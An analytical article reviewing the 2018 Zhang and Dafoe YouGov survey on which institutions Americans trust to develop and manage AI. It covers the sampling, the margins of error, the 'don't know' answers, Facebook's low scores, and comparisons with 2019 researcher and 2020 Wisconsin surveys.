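# Whom Americans trust to develop and manage AI: the Zhang and Dafoe survey and its successors

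## How the 2018 survey was carried out and what it asked

In June 2018 about half of American adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and in the US military (49%) to develop artificial intelligence (AI) in the best interests of the public. Those were the highest scores among 15 institutions, and Facebook, now Meta, came last with 19%.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 adults and published these figures in *Artificial Intelligence*. Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, a University of Oxford group that studies the politics of advanced AI. Allan Dafoe directed the Center. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the work. Zhang later moved to Syracuse University and kept studying opinion about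 AI, including in a survey of local US policymakers (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

Zhang and Dafoe expected public opinion to matter because it had already shaped US policy on immigration, trade, foreign conflicts and climate change. The early debate about AI, however, had gone on mostly among technologists and officials. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a podcast episode about the survey, Zhang said the public is a "key stakeholder" because AI will affect all of society.

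Zhang and Dafoe (2020) had a further reason to ask about trust. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they point to genetically modified food and nanotechnology, where ordinary people also have to rely on experts to judge the risks. People who trust scientists and regulators accept modified food more readily, and people who distrust the food industry tend to oppose it. Another study they cite suggests that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. If AI follows the same pattern, the institutions that Americans trust may affect who regulates it.

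### From a volunteer panel to 2,000 respondents

The polling company YouGov ran the interviews online from 6 to 14 June 2018. For each survey, YouGov chooses whom to invite from a panel of volunteers that anyone can join. In a probability sample, as Gallup explains, researchers start from a list that covers the population, such as all household addresses, and every entry has a known chance of selection. YouGov's sample is not a probability sample because nobody knows the chance that a given American will join the panel.

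YouGov's answer to this problem is sample matching. As YouGov describes the general method, the company first draws a random "target sample" from a census or a high-quality government survey. It can't interview these people, since it has their characteristics but usually no way to reach them. So for each one it looks for the panelist who resembles that person most. Resemblance is a number, the weighted sum of the differences on each trait:

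$$D(i,j)=\sum_k w_k\,d_k(x_{ik},x_{jk})$$

Here $i$ is a person in the target sample, $j$ is a panelist, $d_k$ measures how far apart the two are on trait $k$, such as age, and $w_k$ is that trait's weight. The panelist with the smallest $D$ stands in for person $i$, whom YouGov could not reach.

For Zhang and Dafoe's survey the work went as follows:

1. YouGov built a model of the adult population from the 2016 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. It divided the records into groups and drew people at random within each group, giving a higher chance to records that represent more people.
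2. It interviewed 2,387 panelists and kept the 2,000 who best matched that model on gender, age, race and education.
3. It pooled the 2,000 with the model population and ran a logistic regression to estimate, from age, gender, race or ethnicity, years of education and region, how likely each person was to belong to the model population. That probability is the propensity score. YouGov cut the scores into ten bands and weighted the respondents so that each band had its proper share.
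4. It adjusted the weights again to fit the 2016 presidential vote, and to fit the population's mix of gender, age, race and education taken jointly.

A weight is a multiplier applied to each respondent's answers. If a group makes up 12% of adults but 10% of the sample, each of its members counts 1.2 times. Because of the matching, weighting changed the results of this survey very little. On both trust questions, the weighted and unweighted shares of confident answers differ by less than 1.5 percentage points for every institution.

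### What such a panel can and cannot represent

The 2,000 respondents mirror American adults on the traits that YouGov matched and weighted. They mirror them on anything else only if an assumption that YouGov calls ignorability holds. The assumption is that among people with the same matching traits, those who joined the panel and those who did not would, on average, give the same answers. For example, a 60-year-old woman with a high-school education who enjoys filling in surveys on her laptop represents all women of her age, race and schooling, including those who would never take an online survey. This may be harmless for a question about property taxes, but it is more worrying for a question about confidence in Google, because ease with being online may itself affect the answer.

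YouGov gives computer use as an example of a trait it cannot match on, since every panelist has at least some experience with computers. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) estimated that more than 10% of Americans did not use the internet and so were missing from such panels.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, tested the accuracy of volunteer samples in a 2016 study, *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*. Researchers gave one questionnaire to nine volunteer samples and compared the results with 20 figures from government sources, on matters such as smoking, health insurance and voting. The most accurate sample, labelled I, was off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the least accurate by about 10. YouGov has said that it supplied sample I. All nine samples contained too many politically and civically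 active people. But Pew's own panel, which it had recruited by random telephone dialling, ranked only fifth of the ten samples, largely because it had the same fault.

Weighting removes only part of the error in volunteer samples. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy tested adjustments on more than 30,000 volunteer interviews from three vendors, and the best one reduced the average error from 8.4 points to about 6. The choice of variables mattered more than the technique. Adding political traits such as party and voter registration to the usual demographics reduced the error by another 1.4 points on average, which supports YouGov's decision to adjust its sample to the 2016 vote.

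None of those benchmarks concerns AI, and Pew warned that errors on them need not carry over to opinions. There is no official measure of trust in companies such as Google to check the survey against, so the bias in its trust figures is unknown. After weighting, 36% of respondents reported a college computing course, a computing or engineering degree, or programming experience. Of these respondents, 58% supported the development of AI, compared with 31% of the rest. If the panel has too many people with that background, the survey overstates support for AI, but not necessarily trust in any one institution.

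Comparisons between institutions are probably more reliable than the trust scores themselves. If panelists trust every institution more than other Americans do, all the scores rise but the ranking stays the same. A panel with unusually high trust in technology companies in particular would be a worse problem, because it would also change the ranking.

### The wording

Before the trust questions, respondents read a short definition of AI as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human ..." and that can do so "without explicit human instructions". Each person then saw five current uses of AI, picked at random from a list of 14. The list included blocking spam, translating languages, diagnosing skin cancer, detecting plagiarism and predicting what someone will buy online. None of the uses involved writing essays or holding a conversation. ChatGPT was released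 more than four years later, and the AI these respondents had in mind mostly sorted and predicted things.

Both trust questions begin "How much confidence, if any, do you have in each of the following". The *develop question* ends "to develop AI in the best interests of the public?" The *manage question* is about confidence in each institution "to manage the development and use of AI", also in the public's best interests. Here, *actor* means any institution on either list, whether a company, a government body or a whole category such as "tech companies".

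Respondents ticked their answers in a grid. The choices were "a great deal of confidence" (scored 3 in Zhang and Dafoe's averages), "a fair amount" (2), "not too much" (1), "no confidence" (0) and "I don't know". The *confident share* is the weighted percentage who chose "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

The phrase "in the best interests of the public" ties the answers to a particular kind of trust, but people could still give the same answer for different reasons. Someone may have no confidence in Facebook because they think it is capable but ill-intentioned, and no confidence in the United Nations because they think it is well-intentioned but incapable, yet both answers look the same in the data. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledged in 2020 that they had measured only the public-interest side of trust, and proposed that later surveys ask separately about competence, transparency and honesty.

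### Which actors each question covered

For each question, the software randomly chose five actors from the full list for each respondent to rate, so each person gave up to ten ratings in all. Because the selection was random, the people who rated Facebook should resemble the people who rated the military, and a gap between the two scores reflects the actors rather than the raters. This design also meant that fewer people rated each actor than if every respondent had rated the full list.

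| Actor | People who rated it on the develop question | People who rated it on the manage question |
|---|---:|---:|
| US military | 638 | – |
| US civilian government | 671 | – |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 710 | – |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 656 | – |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 730 | – |
| NATO | 695 | – |
| Non-profit AI research organisation (e.g. OpenAI) | 659 | – |
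| University researchers | 666 | – |
| International research organisation (e.g. CERN) | 645 | 747 |
| Tech companies | 674 | 758 |
| Google | 645 | 767 |
| Facebook | 632 | 741 |
| Apple | 697 | 775 |
| Microsoft | 597 | 771 |
| Amazon | 685 | 784 |
| US federal government | – | 743 |
| US state governments | – | 713 |
| International organisations (e.g. UN, EU) | – | 827 |
| United Nations | – | 802 |
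| Non-government scientific organisation (e.g. AAAI) | – | 792 |
| Partnership on AI | – | 780 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **10,000** |

The manage question covered 13 actors, although the main text of the 2019 report gives 15 for both questions and the 2020 paper repeats that number. The questionnaire in the report's appendix lists 13, and those 13 account for all 10,000 ratings (2,000 people rating five actors each).

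Only seven actors appear on both lists: the CERN-type research organisation and six entries for technology companies. Zhang and Dafoe left each of the others off one list because the question "seemed inappropriate" for them. University researchers, the military and the intelligence agencies therefore have no score for managing AI, though the report's summary merges the two questions and puts researchers and the military at the top for trust to "develop and manage" it. The federal government, the state governments, the UN and the Partnership on AI (an association of technology companies, academics and civil society groups) have no score for developing it. The closest entry to the federal government on the develop list is "the U.S. civilian government", which respondents might well have understood differently.

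Several of the names would have meant little to most people in 2018. The survey gave short explanations of four of them, but these appeared only when a respondent moved the mouse over the name, so some respondents probably never saw them. NATO was described as a military alliance of 28 countries, though it had 29 by then. CERN was described as the European organisation that runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory. Zhang and Dafoe included it because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI centre on the same model. The text for AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described a scientific body that promotes research in AI and its responsible use. OpenAI, which was listed only as an example of a broader category, was described as a non-profit with "backing from tech investors" that sought to develop safe AI. That was accurate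 in June 2018, but nine months later OpenAI announced that it was restructuring into a "capped-profit" company, so its 2018 score is for a different sort of organisation from the one that later polls ask about.

### Margins of error

The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. At the usual 95% level, for a share $p$ among $n$ people in a simple random sample, it is

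$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For university researchers, whom 666 people rated, the result of about 50% has a margin of error of $1.96\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/666}\approx0.038$, or plus or minus 3.8 percentage points. If all 2,000 respondents had rated university researchers, the margin would have been 2.2 points.

Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. To account for this, statisticians multiply the margin by the square root of a number called the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults, has a design effect of 1.68, which would widen a margin of 3.8 points to 4.9. The widening seems to have been smaller in the 2018 survey. Zhang and Dafoe give a margin of 0.08 for Google's average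 score on the develop question, which used a scale from 0 to 3. An unweighted random sample with the same size and spread of answers would have had a margin of about 0.07. Roughly four points either way is a reasonable estimate of the margin for the share of respondents who were confident in any one actor.

The margin of error calculation treats a matched panel as a random sample and leaves out the panel's bias. More interviews shrink the margin of error but do not reduce the bias. When Mercer and colleagues increased the number of interviews from 2,000 to 8,000 under one weighting method, the average margin fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, while the average bias stayed at 6.3.

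### The analysis plan, the data and the "don't know" answers

Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered their analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers can file a plan before they look at their data. This guards against trying one test after another until something looks significant. The plan covered "nearly all" of the analysis in the 2020 paper. The exception was a test they labelled exploratory, of whether trust in institutions predicts support for developing AI. They found no link.

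The 2019 report included a promise to release the data after six months. The Center for the Governance of AI has since put the answers and the analysis code on the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone can recompute the figures. The 2018 survey has also served as a baseline for a 2023 survey that included some of the same people.

In their percentages, Zhang and Dafoe counted "I don't know" answers as a separate category. The 50% who expressed confidence in university researchers are therefore 50% of everyone who was shown that item, including the 15% who answered "I don't know". This means a little-known actor can have a low percentage even if few people actively distrust it.

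To calculate the average scores, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "I don't know" with the overall mean. The published averages make sense only if this was the mean across all actors, about 1.3, rather than each actor's own mean. This pulls every actor's average towards 1.3. On the question about developing AI, university researchers average 1.60 and Facebook 0.79 among people who gave a rating; the published averages are 1.56 and 0.85.

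## What Americans answered in 2018, and how firm the ranking is

Only university researchers reached half on the develop question, and they barely did, with a confident share of 50.15%. Zhang and Dafoe published the full distribution of answers in an appendix to their 2019 report. In weighted percentages, and with an extra column for the confident share among people who gave a rating, the develop question came out as follows:

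| Actor (develop question) | Confident share | No confidence | Don't know | Confident share without "don't know" | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University researchers | 50 | 13 | 15 | 59 | 666 |
| US military | 49 | 14 | 12 | 56 | 638 |
| Tech companies | 44 | 15 | 12 | 51 | 674 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 18 | 11 | 49 | 597 |
| International research organisation (e.g. CERN) | 41 | 17 | 19 | 51 | 645 |
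| Amazon | 40 | 22 | 12 | 46 | 685 |
| Non-profit (e.g. OpenAI) | 40 | 14 | 23 | 52 | 659 |
| Google | 39 | 22 | 13 | 45 | 645 |
| NSA | 38 | 23 | 13 | 43 | 710 |
| Apple | 37 | 22 | 14 | 43 | 697 |
| FBI | 35 | 27 | 12 | 40 | 656 |
| CIA | 35 | 26 | 13 | 40 | 730 |
| NATO | 30 | 23 | 21 | 38 | 695 |
| US civilian government | 30 | 24 | 14 | 34 | 671 |
| Facebook | 19 | 41 | 13 | 22 | 632 |

Few respondents had "a great deal of confidence" in any one actor. The military ranked highest, at 17%, and the others ranged from 4% to 14%.

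On the manage question no actor reached half:

| Actor (manage question) | Confident share | No confidence | Don't know | Confident share without "don't know" | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tech companies | 42 | 20 | 13 | 48 | 758 |
| Partnership on AI | 39 | 16 | 19 | 48 | 780 |
| Non-government scientific organisation (e.g. AAAI) | 38 | 15 | 21 | 48 | 792 |
| Microsoft | 38 | 24 | 15 | 45 | 771 |
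| International research organisation (e.g. CERN) | 37 | 20 | 18 | 46 | 747 |
| Amazon | 35 | 25 | 15 | 42 | 784 |
| Apple | 33 | 24 | 14 | 39 | 775 |
| Google | 33 | 25 | 14 | 39 | 767 |
| United Nations | 29 | 32 | 13 | 33 | 802 |
| International organisations (e.g. UN, EU) | 28 | 27 | 15 | 34 | 827 |
| US federal government | 27 | 32 | 13 | 31 | 743 |
| US state governments | 27 | 30 | 12 | 30 | 713 |
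| Facebook | 21 | 37 | 13 | 24 | 741 |

In the main text, Zhang and Dafoe give 41% for tech companies and 26% for the federal government, but the answers in their appendix add up to 41.8% and 27.1%. Dropping the decimals from each answer before adding gives exactly 41 and 26, so the difference is probably a rounding error. The error doesn't change the finding that Americans had more confidence in tech companies than in the federal government to manage AI. Even Google and Apple were six points ahead of the federal government.

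Respondents may have understood "manage" differently for different actors. If they took it to mean that Google looks after its own AI but the federal government regulates everyone's, the two scores measure confidence in different jobs.

### Trust in the military to manage AI

Zhang and Dafoe explain in a footnote that their summary merges the two questions because the results were similar. That is fair for the seven actors on both lists. Six scored 3 to 6 points lower on managing AI than on developing it, and Facebook scored 3 points higher.

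But nobody rated the military on managing AI. Subtracting the usual few points from its 49% for developing AI would suggest a score of about 45%, but that estimate is weak because it rests almost entirely on scores for technology companies. Someone may trust the armed forces to build a reliable drone and still not want generals to write the rules for software used in hiring.

The merged version appeared in the press. Karen Hao wrote in *MIT Technology Review* (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2019) that no entity was trusted by more than 50% of respondents to develop and manage AI responsibly. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) uses both verbs in its headline, and lists university researchers first and the military second.

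### Which gaps are larger than chance

A gap between two actors has a wider margin of error than either score, because chance affects both scores. For shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ among $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the margin is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

On the develop question, the military's confident share was 49.35% among 638 people, and that of "tech companies" was 44.43% among 674. The gap is 4.9 points and its margin is

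$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.4935\times0.5065}{638}+\frac{0.4443\times0.5557}{674}}\approx0.054$$

or 5.4 points. The true gap could therefore be anything from about 10 points in the military's favour to half a point in the industry's. For the military and Google, whose share was 39.26% among 645 people, the calculation is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.4935\times0.5065}{638}+\frac{0.3926\times0.6074}{645}}\approx0.054$$

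The margin is again 5.4 points, but this gap is 10.1 points, so the military's lead over Google is real. The same method gives these results for other pairs:

| Comparison | Question | Gap in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| University researchers over US military | Develop | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| University researchers over tech companies | Develop | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| US military over tech companies | Develop | 4.9 | 5.4 |
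| US military over Microsoft | Develop | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| US military over Google | Develop | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| US civilian government over Facebook | Develop | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Tech companies over US federal government | Manage | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| US state governments over Facebook | Manage | 5.5 | 4.4 |

These margins are approximate. They leave out the effect of weighting, which makes them a little too narrow. They also treat the two groups of raters as separate, which probably makes them a little too wide, because about 190 people rated both actors in any given pair on the develop question. A gap that only just exceeds its margin, such as the universities' lead over tech companies, is weak evidence of a real difference. The 15 actors make 105 pairs, and about five of those gaps would exceed their margins by chance even if Americans trusted all 15 equally.

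Facebook's last place on the question about developing AI is firm by any of these standards. Its last place on the question about managing AI is less certain, but it probably holds too.

Press coverage was mixed. The data support the headline of the Philadelphia Inquirer's *US military trusted more than Google, Facebook to develop AI* (2019). But the article also says that people had "the most faith" in the military, which is true only of the top answer, chosen by 17% for the military and 14% for university researchers. That gap is within its margin of error too. Among people who gave a rating, the average on the scale from 0 to 3 was 1.59 for the military and 1.60 for university researchers.

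The article also says the question was about AI that "wouldn't pose risks", which is not what YouGov asked. Biometric Update's *Americans trust military and academics over technology companies on responsible AI development* has the same rewording. Its headline ranks the military above the industry as a whole, which the survey can't establish, and its text puts Google ahead of Apple based on a gap of 2.6 points. Dafoe was more careful, telling reporters that no organisation was "highly trusted" to develop AI in the public interest, although people trusted some much more than others.

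### What the "don't know" answers change

When asked about developing AI, 23% of respondents answered "I don't know" for non-profits such as OpenAI, compared with 11% for Microsoft. If "I don't know" answers are excluded, the share expressing confidence in the non-profits rises from 40% to 52%, moving them from seventh place to third. Five actors then exceed 50%: university researchers, the military, the non-profits, CERN-type organisations and tech companies. Microsoft falls just short. On managing AI, no actor exceeds 50% with or without the "I don't know" answers, but excluding them brings scientific organisations and the Partnership on AI level with tech companies.

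Both versions are legitimate. The shares that include "don't know" show how many Americans were ready to express confidence in an actor in June 2018. The shares that exclude it show what people with an opinion thought. These would match everyone's view only if the undecided split the same way, and I see no strong reason to expect that.

When the undecided are dropped, five actors have majorities, but only university researchers and the military are clearly above half. Each actor has roughly 500 to 600 ratings left, so the margin of error is about four points, and a share of 51% or 52% could easily be a minority.

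Many Americans may have had no view on the manage question in particular. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 survey by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that asked who should decide how companies and others design and deploy AI systems. Half the respondents said they didn't know or declined to answer.

### Facebook and the Cambridge Analytica scandal

Facebook stands out even more in the share of respondents with no confidence in it than in the share with confidence. When asked about developing AI, 41% had no confidence in Facebook, compared with 27% for the FBI, the next highest.

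The survey may have picked up temporary anger at Facebook. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress on 10 and 11 April. Cambridge Analytica announced on 2 May that it was shutting down, and YouGov began its interviews five weeks later.

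Zhang and Dafoe reply that the distrust was older. They ran a pilot on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and respondents already had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in other actors to develop and regulate AI. Zhang suggested on the Future of Life Institute podcast that news coverage of manipulation on Facebook around the 2016 election might explain this.

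The pilot is good evidence that Facebook had a trust problem before the scandal, but it doesn't show how big the problem was. People who do paid tasks on Mechanical Turk are not a representative sample, and Zhang and Dafoe describe the gap without giving percentages.

A survey by the technology site The Verge and Reticle Research had a similar result. It covered 1,520 people between 28 September and 10 October 2017, according to MarketingProfs. More of them greatly distrusted Facebook than Amazon, Google, Apple or Microsoft, according to a summary on MacSurfer, although Twitter was the least trusted overall.

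Polls from 2018 found large gaps in trust between tech companies, but they asked about personal data rather than AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Raw Story (2018) carried in March, 41% trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws, against 66% for Amazon, 62% for Google and 60% for Microsoft. By November, 22% trusted Facebook with their personal information and 49% trusted Amazon, according to *Facebook Is the Least Trusted Major Tech Company* (Vanian, 2018).

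There is also some sign that the Cambridge Analytica scandal reduced trust in Facebook. The Social Shake-Up's *Facebook Now Least Trusted Name in Technology, Multiple Surveys Find* describes early results from Business Insider Intelligence, in which 81% of respondents had little or no confidence that Facebook would protect their data. The researchers thought confidence might have fallen significantly since their 2017 survey. Without the scandal, Facebook would probably still have come last in June 2018, but perhaps by less than 11 points.

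### Why "tech companies" scored higher than most named companies

The category "tech companies" scored at least as well as every company the survey named. On both questions, Microsoft's score was close enough to the category's that the difference could be chance. Apple scored 8 points lower than the category on each question, and Google scored 5 points lower on developing AI and 9 points lower on managing it.

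Unfamiliarity can't explain why people trusted tech companies as a category more than the individual companies, because they answered "I don't know" about as often for both. On the develop question, 10% had a great deal of confidence in tech companies, and 10% to 12% said the same of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple. The difference was in the less confident answers. For the category, 34% had a fair amount of confidence and 15% had none, compared with 26% and 22% for Apple.

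I suspect a name gives people something specific to object to, such as a product they dislike or a news story they remember. "Tech companies" also covers thousands of firms, and respondents may be thinking of better ones than these five. The survey can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a poll that asks about "tech companies" will probably show more trust than one that asks about Google or Apple by name, even if nobody has changed their mind.

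### Confidence in AI developers or in institutions generally

Respondents may have judged companies on their general opinion of them, without thinking much about AI. In another part of the survey, YouGov asked 493 respondents which of ten technologies use AI. Only 36% picked Facebook's photo tagging, 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked Netflix or Amazon recommendations. If most people didn't think these services used AI, they can hardly have judged the companies on their record with it.

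The order of the actors fits that explanation. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans trust the military and scientists* reports that in 2016, 79% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests, and 76% had it in scientists. Fewer than half had it in business leaders or elected officials. By January 2019, the figures were 82% for the military and 86% for scientists, according to Gizmodo. In the podcast, Zhang said the military's high score had surprised her, since people in AI policy worry about autonomous weapons, but she noted that Americans also trust the military and university researchers on other matters.

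General trust doesn't explain why the scores are so low, however. In Pew's 2016 survey, 79% of Americans trusted the military and 76% trusted scientists. In 2018, only 49% trusted the military to develop AI, and 50% trusted university researchers to do so. Dropping the "don't know" answers raises the AI figures only to 56% and 59%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the samples, and "scientists" are not quite the same group as "university researchers". But the gap is large enough to suggest that AI made people more hesitant about institutions they otherwise trusted.

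This comparison is harder to make for technology companies. *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies* (Smith 2018) reports on a Pew survey of 4,594 adults from 29 May to 11 June 2018, which overlapped with YouGov's interviews. Only 28% trusted major technology companies to do what is right most of the time or just about always. That is well below the 44% who were confident in tech companies to develop AI, but another 58% in Pew's survey trusted the companies "some of the time", and many of them might have chosen "a fair amount of confidence" if Pew had offered it. Although 55% thought technology companies had too much power and influence, 74% said the companies had done more good than bad in their own lives, so the same people could be suspicious of the companies' power and pleased with their products.

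### Trust in institutions and support for AI

Americans with less confidence in the nanotechnology industry's business leaders see greater risks in nanotechnology, and people who distrust the food industry tend to oppose genetically modified food. Zhang and Dafoe found no similar link for AI in an exploratory test.

They used regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with another while holding other traits constant. The outcome was support for developing AI, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). They sorted the actors into companies, international bodies, US government bodies and others, including universities and non-profits, and compared the first three groups with the last. They ran one regression using the develop question and another using the manage question. All six coefficients were between −0.03 and 0.02, with standard errors of 0.02 or 0.03, so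 none was distinguishable from zero.

I doubt that we can conclude much from this null result. The paper doesn't make clear whether people's confidence ratings went into the model. The model may have used only labels for the types of actor that each person rated. A regression normally has a comparison group when its variables are labels, and the model's 79 degrees of freedom also fit this reading, with 3 for actor types, 19 for demographic variables and 57 for the products of the two. But three trust scores would give the same count. If only the labels went in, the coefficients would be close to zero whatever Americans thought, because the software chose at random which actors each person rated. Anyone can check which variables were used in the public data and code.

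Each respondent rated only five actors per question. On the question about developing AI, the average respondent rated two corporate actors and fewer than one international body, so the ratings are a noisy measure of a person's trust in either group. If the regression did include these ratings, this noise would pull their coefficients towards zero.

Both questions covered only trust to act in the public interest. Someone may think Google is selfish but very competent, and support AI because they expect useful products from it. Separate questions about competence and honesty might reveal a link between trust and support that these two questions missed.

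## Surveys from 2019 to 2025 that asked about a similar list of actors

The surveys most similar to the 2018 one asked AI researchers, Americans and people in other countries whom they trusted to act in the public's interest. Each changed the wording, the list of institutions or the answer options, so a ten-point difference from 2018 can come entirely from those changes. The order of the actors is usually easier to compare than their percentages.

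### Machine learning researchers in 2019

A year after the public survey, Zhang, Dafoe and four colleagues put a similar question to AI researchers. They emailed 3,030 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Respondents had weaker citation records than the people who didn't reply and were more likely to work at a university.

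The survey asked researchers to suppose that each organisation was "in a position to strongly shape" the development and use of advanced AI, and then to say how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests. Unlike the 2018 questions, this wording separates an organisation's motives from its ability. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure trust in each organisation's benevolence and integrity, so they told respondents to take its power for granted. Each researcher rated five randomly chosen actors on a slider from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

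| Actor | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018: develop | US public, 2018: manage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-government scientific organisations (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | – | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research organisation (e.g. CERN) | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | – | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | – | 1.06 |
| OpenAI (in 2018, an example of a non-profit) | 1.50 | 1.44 | – |
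| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| US government (in 2018, "civilian" and "federal") | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The table uses the separate 2018 scores for developing and managing AI. Zhang and colleagues combine them in their own comparison, but their combined figure for Facebook, 0.78, is lower than both of the scores it is supposed to average.

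Roughly 100 to 130 researchers rated most of these actors, so the margin of error on each average is between 0.12 and 0.18. Researchers and the public gave Google and Microsoft almost the same scores for developing AI, and both groups put Facebook last among the American companies. The only other companies that researchers scored as low as Facebook were Alibaba (0.57) and Baidu (0.50), both Chinese.

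Researchers trusted scientific and international bodies far more than the public did. Some of that gap may come from the wording. Respondents were told to assume that the UN could control AI, so doubting that it ever could was no reason to give it a lower rating. University researchers, whom the public trusted most, were not on the list. If they had been, respondents would largely have been rating themselves, since four in five worked in academia.

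### Why researchers and the public disagree about the military

The US military scored 1.56 with the public and 0.73 with researchers working in the United States. The second score comes from only 56 researchers, but the 0.83-point gap has a margin of error of about 0.21, so the small sample can't explain it.

The 17 raters who took their first degree at an American university gave the military 0.92, still well below the public's score, so the low rating doesn't just reflect foreign researchers, who might have less reason to trust America's armed forces. General distrust of the federal government doesn't explain it either, because researchers working in the US gave the US government 1.11, close to the public's 1.05 for the federal government on managing AI. Researchers based outside the US also rated their own government (1.33) above their own military (0.83).

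A likelier reason is that researchers were thinking about what armed forces would do with AI. In the same survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets without a human. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Some 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Defense Department project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

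Zhang and colleagues suggest that the public was expressing its general trust in the military. If so, the two groups were judging different things. The wording may also add to the gap, because an army that "strongly shapes" advanced AI sounds more alarming than one that develops some of it.

### The Wisconsin survey of early 2020

Calice, Bao and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison again surveyed the general public for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They hired YouGov, which interviewed a matched sample of 2,700 adults online in February and March 2020. The definition of AI was nearly the same as in 2018. Respondents said how much they trusted each of 12 groups "to keep society's best interest in mind" during the development of AI.

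The headline figures are low, at 23% for university scientists, 9.5% for Facebook and 8.5% for Congress. Much of the drop from 2018 comes from the answer options. In 2018, a person with moderate trust in Google would probably have chosen "a fair amount of confidence", the second of four answers, and counted as confident. The Wisconsin scale had five answers: "do not trust", "mostly do not trust", "somewhat trust", "mostly trust" and "trust very much". The same person would probably have chosen "somewhat trust", which the headline figures exclude because they count only the top two answers.

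Adding "somewhat trust" raises every figure:

| Group | "Mostly trust" or "trust very much" | With "somewhat trust" added |
|---|---:|---:|
| University scientists | 23% | 62% |
| Law enforcement agencies (e.g. the FBI) | 19% | 54% |
| Industry scientists | 18% | 58% |
| US court system | 18% | 54% |
| Digital rights groups | 17% | 55% |
| White House | 16% | 42% |
| Amazon | 15% | 46% |
| Apple | 14% | 45% |
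| Google | 14% | 45% |
| Agencies that regulate AI | 14% | 53% |
| Facebook | 9.5% | 29.5% |
| Congress | 8.5% | 34.6% |

One way to see why the order mostly survives is to treat trust as a quantity. Let $T_a$ be a respondent's trust in actor $a$, and let $c$ be the level above which the respondent counts as trusting it. The reported share is then

$$S_a(c)=\Pr(T_a>c)$$

Raising the cut-off $c$ lowers the share for every actor, and it can change the order of two actors if opinion about one of them is more spread out. More people trusted the White House "very much" than trusted the regulators that much (5.5% against 2.6%), but far more also did not trust it at all (39% against 22%), so the White House leads on the strict count and trails by ten points on the loose one. Facebook and Congress also swap places, though their one-point gap on the strict count could easily be chance.

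Party explains much of the spread in trust. Donald Trump was president, and 68% of Republicans trusted the White House at least somewhat, compared with 27% of Democrats. University scientists, who ranked highest nationally, were trusted by 79% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans.

The looser count comes close to the 2018 results on developing AI. The Wisconsin table has no "don't know" answers, so it should be compared with the 2018 shares that leave them out, which were 59% for university researchers, 46% for Amazon and 45% for Google. The match is partly luck, since "somewhat" and "a fair amount" don't mean the same thing. The exception is law enforcement, which scored 54%, well ahead of Google, whereas the FBI scored 40% in 2018 and trailed Google. Respondents may have been thinking of their local police. The military can't be compared because the Defense Department appeared only as an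 example of an agency that regulates AI.

Calice and colleagues also asked about the same 12 groups' protection of "your data privacy". On the strict count, no group's score differed by more than two points between the privacy and AI questions. University scientists had 22% on privacy and 23% on AI, and Google had 14% on both. This is good evidence that people mostly report their general opinion of an institution, whatever technology the question mentions.

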